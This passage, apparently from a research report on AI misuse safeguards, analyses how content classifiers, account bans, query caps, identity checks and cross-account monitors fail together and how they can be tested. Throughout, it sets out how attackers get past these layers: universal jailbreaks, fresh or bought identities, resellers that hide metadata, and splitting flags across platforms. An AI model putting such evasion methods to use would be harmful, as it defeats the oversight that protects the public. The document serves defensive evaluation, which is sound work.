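Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole system. When Yang added more rules, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that three language models together had missed.

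Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected open model. With the strongest safeguard removed, the other six together let through 57% of attacks. The estimate from testing each one separately was 47%, and the best of the six alone let through 65%. Multiplying or otherwise combining separate test results can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

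The strongest safeguard, a content classifier, let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another, even though the second attacker had about a thirtieth of the first one's search budget. A joint failure rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the set of layers. The full system also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, so adding layers can make a service nearly useless.

Brown and colleagues' monitor, which groups similar conversations from many accounts, comes closest to a test of an account control. In their easier test, clustering missed between half and three quarters of the attacks that the classifier alone had missed, assuming it didn't lose any that the classifier had caught. Because the clustering used the classifier's scores, the test doesn't give a separate failure rate for clustering or a value of $\rho$.

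### How much each control shares with the classifier

The table ranks four controls, starting with the one that shares the least.

| Control | What it shares with the classifier | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plain query caps | Nothing directly | The attack fits within the cap, or the attacker has enough accounts |
| Identity and payment checks | Nothing directly, but they mostly serve to enforce bans | Forged documents, cheap phone numbers, recruited or stolen identities |
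| Clusters judged by a language model | Often the classifier's scores, and a similar kind of judge | Queries that look unrelated, or that look like honest traffic |
| Bans triggered by classifier flags | All of their evidence | The classifier misses the attacker's queries |

A query cap is more likely to fail when the content classifier is weak, even though the two controls use different evidence. A plain cap counts every query regardless of its wording, so a jailbreak doesn't get around it, but the classifier affects how many queries the attacker needs. Suppose a cap allows 20 attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the cap stops the attacker 98% of the time. If a weakness in the classifier raises that chance to 10%, the cap stops the attacker only 12% of the time.

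Classifiers and query caps also tend to fail on the same requests, because some requests are easier than others. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, how easily the unprotected model answered each harmful request accounted for 71% of the correlation between layers, excluding the strongest layer. An easy request is more likely to get past a classifier, and it needs fewer attempts, so it is also more likely to succeed within a cap.

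Model extraction through ordinary answers is a better case for independence. An attacker who wants 150,000 examples has to send about 150,000 queries no matter how good the classifier is, because the queries themselves are harmless.

Identity and payment checks happen before the first query, so its wording doesn't affect them either, but they fail for other reasons. According to Lawfare, intermediaries who sell access to users in China generate fake IDs, and if those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the check in person.

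An identity check helps mainly by making a ban hard to escape. It doesn't by itself stop anyone from asking a harmful question, and the provider needs a reason to impose the ban. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that combines identity checks with bans. The developer bans users based on incidents that its classifiers log, so if the classifiers log nothing, it has no ban to enforce. The identity check may still deter someone who fears the police, since the developer also reports the worst cases to them.

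Clusters add evidence from other accounts' queries, which a classifier doesn't have. But Brown and colleagues' monitor still uses the classifier's scores to choose which clusters to examine. A query that misleads the classifier may also mislead the language model that gives the verdict.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, and a majority vote of five gained less than half the reliability that independent failures would have brought. Other work it reviews found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. In an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that people had written independently also failed on the same inputs, because people with similar training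 make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

A provider can reduce the overlap by choosing some clusters without using the classifier's scores. For instance, it could examine groups of new accounts that send similar queries at the same time. It would then have to look through more homework questions and company scripts to find an attack.

### How a weaker classifier weakens a ban

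Bans that count flags are last in the ranking because they have no evidence of their own. Suppose a provider bans an account after $k$ flags, and the classifier flags a share $s$ of the attacker's queries. If the flags are independent, the ban comes on average after

$$\frac{k}{s}$$

queries. By then, the attacker has sent about $k(1-s)/s$ queries that the classifier didn't flag. The table uses $k = 5$.

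| Share flagged, $s$ | Queries before the ban | Unflagged queries before the ban | Chance of sending 100 queries without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | practically zero |
| 5% | 100 | 95 | 44% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 995 | over 99.9% |

When $s$ falls by a factor of 100, from 50% to 0.5%, the number of unflagged queries rises by a factor of 199, because the account lasts longer and a larger share of its queries goes unflagged. At $s = 0$, the account is never banned.

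Lowering $k$ helps, but not enough to make up for such a weak classifier. Even if the first flag triggered a ban, an attacker at $s = 0.5\%$ would send 200 queries on average.

Account bans work better when the threshold for counting a query as suspicious is lower than the threshold for blocking it. Suppose the classifier scores only 0.5% of an attacker's queries high enough to block, but 5% high enough to count. Counting that 5%, rather than only the blocked queries, would trigger the ban after about 100 queries instead of 1,000. Honest customers would also collect more flags, so the provider would probably want a person to review an account before banning it. The ban would still depend on the same classifier, so a jailbreak that lowered all its scores would defeat both thresholds.

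Random checks avoid this dependence. If reviewers read one query in 10,000, they have about a 10% chance of reading at least one of an attacker's 1,000 queries, however harmless the queries look to the classifier. On a service with ten million queries a day, reviewers would have to read 1,000 a day, nearly all of them from honest customers' conversations.

OpenAI also tightens its other safeguards based on an account's history. OpenAI says its extra checks can extend to everything an account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra after that account makes many risky requests about hacking or biology. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

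This kind of link between layers helps the provider once the classifier raises the first flags. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of an attacker's queries at first and 20% after the second flag. The fifth flag then comes after about 55 queries instead of 100. But an attacker whose jailbreak triggers no flags never faces the stricter checks.

### Finding a jailbreak and using it

A classifier may flag nearly every query while an attacker searches for a jailbreak. If it flags 99% of attempts and the provider bans accounts after five flags, each account lasts about five attempts, and a search of 1,000 attempts uses up about 200 accounts. Once the attacker finds a jailbreak, the classifier may flag almost none of the queries that use it, so the same ban may have no effect.

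The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports a search that took hundreds of thousands of queries. The search would probably have led to bans on ordinary accounts, but the testers' accounts were exempt. The finished jailbreaks also worked on new questions.

Even if the provider bans all 200 accounts used in the search for a jailbreak, the attacker can use the jailbreak from a new account with a clean record. The bans help only if the provider can link the new account to the old ones or uses the failed attempts to improve the classifier.

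Some finished jailbreaks don't get past the classifier every time, so account-level monitoring can still detect their use. If the classifier flags 20% of the queries that use such a jailbreak, a policy of banning accounts after five flags would allow about 25 queries, and the attacker may have 20 useful answers by then. The ban would interrupt a task that needs hundreds of answers, but it would come too late to stop one that needs four.

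In 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks used for hacking. It scores how easily an attacker can obtain a jailbreak separately from how much effort and skill it takes to use. On the first score, a public jailbreak gets the highest mark, and one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential gets zero. The other two scores cover how much the jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools and how many kinds of task it works on.

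Account controls are less effective against a jailbreak that is hard to find but easy to use. They may catch the person who searches for it, but everyone who gets a copy can skip the search.

The provider can respond by shortening how long a jailbreak works. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price drops to what a novice attacker might pay. It adds these jailbreaks to the training data and updates its models every 24 hours. A cap of 1,000 queries a day would then limit each account to at most about 1,000 answers before the fix.

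A provider that has kept recent queries can search them for a newly discovered jailbreak and ban the accounts that used it. This lets the provider act on queries it missed at the time, but only if somebody discovers the jailbreak while the records still exist.

### Causes that defeat several layers at once

Two layers can work in entirely different ways and still fail for the same reason, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, explains that even a small common cause can dominate the risk when each layer is otherwise reliable.

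Suppose each of two layers fails 5% of the time, including 1% of the time when the same cause defeats both. Both then fail about 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. The common cause accounts for about 86% of these joint failures, so improving either layer in other respects would barely reduce them.

Four such causes matter for hosted models.

| Cause | Content classifier | Bans after flags | Caps per account | Identity checks | Clusters across accounts |
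|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh identities | Works | Fail | Fail | Fail | Work |
| A jailbreak found elsewhere | Fails | Fail | Work | Work, but don't prevent its use | Weaker |
| Access through a reseller | Works | Weaker | Weaker | Fail | Weaker |
| An open-weight model | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

An attacker who opens a new account gets a new query allowance and starts with no flags. Clustering related accounts is meant to counter this, but it may find only some of them. In one of Khilar's tests, a monitor flagged only five of an attacker's 50 accounts, so banning those five would have left the attacker with the other 45.

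A jailbreak found elsewhere, for example on an older model, can defeat both the classifier and any ban based on its flags, without a single failed attempt on the target model. A plain cap still limits how many answers each account gets. An attacker who also uses fresh identities can get around the cap, and account clustering is then the only control in the table that might still detect the attack. Clustering may fail too if it uses the classifier's scores.

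**Resellers** hide who sends each query. The US agencies' advisory on model copying, quoted by Defense One (2026), describes requests sent through the model companies' own interfaces, cloud providers and "third-party aggregators that automatically obfuscate user metadata". The provider's classifier can still read each query, but the provider can't easily tell which queries come from the same person. Banning a reseller's account cuts off all its customers, who, according to Lawfare, include students, professors and software developers as well as companies that copy models.

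Khilar warns that a copying campaign that relays real users' requests may be invisible to any monitor that checks only queries, because the queries are genuine and only the use of the answers is unauthorised.

Resellers cause problems for attackers too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studies "shadow APIs", which sell indirect access to leading models, including in places the providers don't serve. Buyers often can't verify that they're getting the model they paid for. An attacker trying to copy a leading model might therefore train on a cheaper model's answers without knowing.

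Anthropic found that some attackers also spread their traffic across a provider's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. If three services count flags separately and each bans at five, an attacker can collect four flags on each, twelve in total, without being banned.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The provider's controls don't affect someone who runs the model on their own computer, since the provider never receives their queries. This matters only for tasks that the open model can do well enough, where even perfect controls on a hosted model would prevent little harm. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure the risk that an AI assistant adds to what attackers could already do without it. By that measure, every improvement in open models reduces what a provider's controls can achieve.

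### Can a provider manage misuse without a robust model?

The strongest argument for account controls starts from the premise that attackers will jailbreak the model. An AI safety researcher argued in 2024 that a provider could still prevent catastrophic misuse, without models much more robust than those of the time. The researcher assumed that building a biological weapon with a model's help would take at least hundreds of queries. The provider would then only have to detect one of them before the attacker finished, and keep the attacker banned.

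In the proposal, the provider removes dangerous biology from its main model and offers it only through a separate service that requires a passport. Several automated monitors check for signs of weapons work and attempted jailbreaks, and experts read the most suspicious queries. Anyone caught faces a permanent ban and a report to the police.

Suppose the experts can read 0.1% of the queries, and each harmful query has only a 5% chance of being among them. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching an attacker within $n$ queries is

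$$1 - 0.95^n .$$

| Harmful queries needed | Chance of catching the attacker in time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

A monitor that misses 95% of harmful queries would thus catch nearly every attacker who needs 100 such queries. With 200 such attackers, at least one would still be likely to finish undetected. The proposal addresses this risk by having the provider either shut down the biology service or make the monitoring much more reliable if more than three investigations are open at once.

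For cybercrime, the proposal allows more failures, because a model mostly makes hacking cheaper and large-scale damage might take 100,000 queries or more. But the provider can't easily move hacking skills to a separate service, since programmers need many of them too. It also may not be able to require a passport from every customer, which would make bans easier to evade.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so the company places safeguards along the whole chain. Some of its automated systems look for patterns across conversations that no single moment would reveal. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards at each one, the chance of completing all five is about 3%.

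The weakness of these calculations is that they treat each query or step as independent. A jailbreak that works on one step may work on all of them, in which case the chance of completing the five-step attack stays near 50%. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for such universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6.

The same problem affects the 5% monitor. Suppose it catches 10% of the queries from half of all attackers and none from the other half, who have found a way past it. Its average catch rate is still 5%, but half of the attackers now finish 100 queries, rather than 0.6% of them. A provider that knows only the average can't tell these two situations apart.

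An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that the monitor never catches. Suppose a classifier and a monitor each miss 5% of possible inputs, independently, so 0.25% get past both. An attacker who tries 1,000 unrelated inputs has a 92% chance of finding at least one that does. If that input keeps working, the attacker can reuse it, and both layers will fail every time. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that McKenzie and colleagues (2026) defeated a series of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

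Account controls make this search more expensive, which another content classifier doesn't do by itself. At a 0.25% success rate per attempt, the attacker needs 400 attempts on average. If the provider bans each account after five flags, those attempts use up about 80 accounts, which cost about $21 at the US price of a phone verification and $1,600 at $20 each. A weaker classifier would reduce the number of attempts needed, but the price of each new account depends on the identity check. If accounts are cheap, the ban adds almost nothing to the cost of the attack.

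The attacker also knows less about the account controls than about the classifier. The attacker sees immediately when the classifier blocks a query, but a ban may come days later and for undisclosed reasons, so the attacker can't safely assume that the last query caused it. Delaying bans therefore helps against a long search, but it also gives an attacker with a working jailbreak more time to use it.

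Avoiding detection can also make an attack less useful. Khilar trained small models on the answers from different copying campaigns. The campaigns that escaped every monitor produced at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. A copier might make up some of the difference by sending more queries, but that would give the provider more time to find the accounts.

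## How can these controls be tested?

Testers can check a content classifier by sending it harmful queries and counting the ones it misses. Testing a ban takes more work, because the tester has to lose an account, return with another and record the time and money this took. Published red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards with the provider's permission, often omits this test.

### What red-teaming leaves out

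The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was exempt from bans during its long search for a jailbreak. OpenAI also gives outside testers access that ordinary customers don't get. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private organisations tested the model through a special interface that gave feedback on blocks at different stages of the safeguards. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

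The extra feedback makes this a demanding test of the classifiers, but the test shows little about how well bans work. An ordinary attacker might have had to keep replacing banned accounts, and OpenAI's description of the test doesn't include how many accounts, queries or days it involved. OpenAI describes its account enforcement separately, but reports no results from testing whether it stops anyone.

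OpenAI reports some measures of attack effort. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 GPU hours, counting only the computing used to run the model under attack. The attackers had access to that model's hidden reasoning and to internal safeguard policies, so nobody can use the figure to work out how much effort an outsider would need. Another test shows how well the model resists attacks as the number of attempts grows, but OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that protect the model in normal use.

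AISI measures jailbreaking effort in expert time, and found that one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much effort as the other. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Expert time is more informative than a success rate, but it doesn't show how many accounts an attack would need. If a provider banned an attacker every ten minutes, five hours of work would use up 30 accounts.

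Testers with inside access can still improve enforcement. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that AISI found over a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI fixed its policy enforcement as well as its classifiers. Anthropic publishes less about enforcement. It said in September 2026 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but its proposed severity scale for jailbreaks does not score how many accounts or queries an attack uses up.

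Success rates from different tests are also hard to compare, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that a measured rate depends on the attack, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, as well as the model. A 1% success rate means something different for a team that loses its account after five flags than for a team that never loses its account.

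### What a test should report

Suppose a red team searches for the same jailbreak twice, first without account bans and then with them. In the second search, the provider bans each account after five attempts. New accounts cost $20, queries cost one cent, and the team can open ten accounts a day. These figures are invented.

| | Bans off | Bans on |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 0.1% | 0.1% |
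| Queries to first success | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accounts used | 1 | 200 |
| Days | 1 | 20 |
| Total cost | $30 | $4,010 |

The success rate is the same in both runs, so reporting it alone would not show what the bans achieved. The team should also report what it paid for accounts. At the US price of 26 cents per phone verification, the second search would cost only $62.

Several teams should each run a search, because a single team may get lucky. If four teams succeed within 10 days and a fifth has not succeeded after 30, the report should include the fifth as "no success in 30 days". Leaving it out would make the controls look weaker than they are.

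The report should then describe what happened after each block or ban, including whether the team continued from a new account, how quickly it did so, and whether the provider recognised and banned that account too. It should also state how many useful answers the team had already collected and whether its jailbreak still worked. Otherwise, a ban that delays an attacker by an hour would count as one detection, the same as a ban that ends the attack.

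The test tasks need to be hard enough that the hosted model makes a difference. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures how much more an attacker achieves with a strong, guarded model than with a weak one that refuses nothing.

A provider could do well on all these measures by banning nearly everyone, so a test also has to include legitimate users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on its context, so these users should ask for the same things as the attackers. For example, a toxicologist's questions about poisons are a much better test than requests for recipes.

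In tests by the organisation SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra and its biological safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of benign requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. These figures cover single requests, but a test of bans has to follow whole accounts over weeks, because a customer can lose an account through a series of small mistakes.

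Such a test needs many accounts. If the provider wrongly bans a share $p$ of legitimate accounts, the chance that none of $n$ test accounts is banned is $(1-p)^n$. If none of 300 accounts is banned, the testers can be 95% confident that $p$ is below 1%. For a provider with ten million customers, 1% is 100,000 people. Showing that $p$ is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 accounts with no bans.

### The UK AI Security Institute's guidance

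UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. For example, a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use.
2. List the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep attackers out entirely, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective over time.
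3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work, for example by red-teaming them separately or together. Outside organisations should produce some of this evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and let outsiders review the reasoning.

A content classifier is a system safeguard, while bans and identity checks are access safeguards. A developer that follows the guidance therefore has to list its bans and collect evidence about them too. Rate limits are harder to categorize, because an attacker still has access to the model and is restricted only in how much they can query it.

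The guidance leaves developers to write their own requirements, so the value of a test depends heavily on how precise those requirements are. Almost any safeguards would meet a requirement as vague as "Our safeguards must deter abuse." A more precise one, such as "A person with $1,000 and one month must not obtain more than ten harmful answers," gives a red team a budget, a deadline and a clear threshold for failure.

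### From bans to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues, some of whom worked at AISI, show how a developer could use such tests in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. They model the attacker as a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that an attacker might make. A red team then tries to get useful answers to them from the protected model. The developer plots how much time each tester spends evading safeguards to get a given number of requests answered.

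During this main evaluation, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, but doesn't actually ban them. Constant bans would leave the testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. To set the penalty, a separate red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods, which the testers can't use.

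This design partly captures how bans depend on the classifier, since a tester whose jailbreak sets off no flags gets no penalty. But a fixed penalty per ban is realistic only if an attacker's twentieth account is as easy to get as the first. It may be harder if the provider links the accounts, or easier once the attacker has found a reliable seller.

The developer next converts time into risk. Suppose a novice would make $Q$ requests a day to an unprotected model, so that $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. Let $E(r)$ be the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for those requests, including the penalties for bans. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker makes the same progress as before, only later:

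$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Here $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ is the chance that an attempt lasting $t$ days succeeds with the unprotected model, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ is the chance with the protected one. The expected damage per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from each success, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates $R$ for the protected model and subtracts the value of $R$ for a world without the model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

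Suppose an attacker needs 300 answers and asks for five a day, which takes 60 days. The attacker has a 10% chance of causing the harm after getting all 300 answers, and no chance before then. Evading the classifiers takes another 40 days and leads to 20 bans. If each ban delays the attacker by three days, the bans add 60 more days. Without the model, reaching the same 10% chance takes 200 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Successes per 100 attempts | Added by the model |
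|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 2% | 0.2 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 30% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Safeguards without bans | 100 | 15% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Safeguards with bans | 160 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The bans reduce the added risk from 1.3 successes per 100 attempts to 0.3, because fewer attackers are willing to continue for so long. This reduction depends almost entirely on the three-day penalty. If replacing an account took an hour, 20 bans would add less than a day and the benefit would nearly disappear. Testers measuring the penalty therefore need as much money as the attackers. At the US price, $30,000 would buy about 115,000 phone verifications.

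Safeguards can also fail after release, so the developer in the example keeps testing and must correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a new jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to make progress, so a correction within one month was fast enough.

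It would be too slow for a harm that takes only a few days. Clymer and colleagues also say that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a small number of requests can cause significant harm, as with many split tasks. They call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It counts only the attacker's time, so it leaves out the effect of bans in deterring people who worry about the police.

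### Testing whether two layers fail together

A developer that measures its safeguards separately also needs to know whether they miss the same attacks. In a hypothetical test, a red team runs 400 attacks against a classifier and an account control. Both record how they would have responded without stopping any attack, so the testers can see both responses to each one.

| | Account control catches | Account control misses | Total |
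|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier catches | 312 | 48 | 360 |
| Classifier misses | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The classifier misses 10% of the attacks and the account control misses 20%. If they failed independently, both would miss about 2%, or eight attacks. Independent failures would produce more than 14 joint misses less than 1% of the time, so the 32 observed are strong evidence that the two controls tend to miss the same attacks. The account control misses 80% of the attacks that get past the classifier, compared with 13% of those the classifier catches. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 in the formula for joint failures.

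The testers should then look for the cause. If the account control counts the classifier's flags, they can repeat the test with a version that ignores them. A fall in joint misses from 32 to about eight would suggest that the shared flags were responsible. The testers also have to check that the 32 attacks really differ. If all of them are variations of one jailbreak, the test has found only one weakness.

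Another possible cause is the mix of attackers. Suppose experts carried out 50 of the 400 attacks and beginners the other 350.

| Attackers | Attacks | Classifier misses | Account control misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Beginners | 350 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Among the experts, each layer misses 80% of attacks. If the layers failed independently, both would miss 32 of the experts' attacks, which is what the test found. The layers seem to fail together only because the same people are good at beating both. Experts get past both layers 64% of the time and beginners never do, so the overall figure of 8% describes neither group. A provider that faces mostly experts would greatly underestimate how often attacks get past both layers if it relied on that figure.

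Even a test with the right mix of people can give misleading results if the attackers can't adapt. Real attackers who saw the results would drop the 368 attacks that failed and reuse the 32 that worked. The developer therefore needs a second test with both layers on, where attackers can change their queries, pace and accounts after each block.

Kaur's work shows why the choice of attackers matters so much. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds if the controls are weak, and $q_0$ the chance if they are strong. After $n$ independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the controls are weak change by a factor of

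$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n .$$

In one of Kaur's examples, attackers beat weak controls 90% of the time and strong controls 10% of the time. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the controls are weak by nine. Attackers who follow a fixed script might beat weak controls 5% of the time and strong ones 1%. Twenty failures by those attackers would divide the odds by only 2.3. Attackers who nearly always win are not much more useful for testing, because their success rate barely depends on how good the controls are.

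### Who can run such a test?

None of the test results above shows how many accounts an attacker would need to get past the limits and bans on a deployed AI service. In the closest outside test, researchers bought phone verifications for fake Facebook accounts. They tested a live service's sign-up check, but not what happens after a ban.

Outsiders running the full test on an AI provider would face serious obstacles. Opening accounts under false names generally breaks a provider's terms and, depending on the country, may break laws on fraud or computer misuse. Buying accounts also gives money to the people who supply real attackers. If the test succeeds, the researchers may end up with dangerous information. Honest customers may also lose access if the provider mistakenly links them to the test accounts.

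Official reporting channels focus on jailbreaks. Anthropic lets security researchers report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. On its severity scale, a finding that gives attackers no new capability is "informational". An easy way to return after a ban would presumably get that rating, although it would make every jailbreak search easier. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that even the system for reporting jailbreaks doesn't work properly.

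A provider can remove many of these obstacles by authorising the test and telling only a few employees about it. The staff and software that enforce the rules would then treat the testers like any other customers. To avoid producing dangerous answers, the provider could forbid a harmless subject for the test, such as the rules of an invented board game. The classifier might be better or worse at recognising that subject than a real threat, so the test would measure the bans more reliably than the classifier. An outside organisation should choose the testers and publish the results, because the provider has an interest in good results.

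Even authorised testers couldn't use stolen identities or pay strangers to pass identity checks for them, as some resellers do, so experts would still have to estimate how much these methods lower the price of an account.
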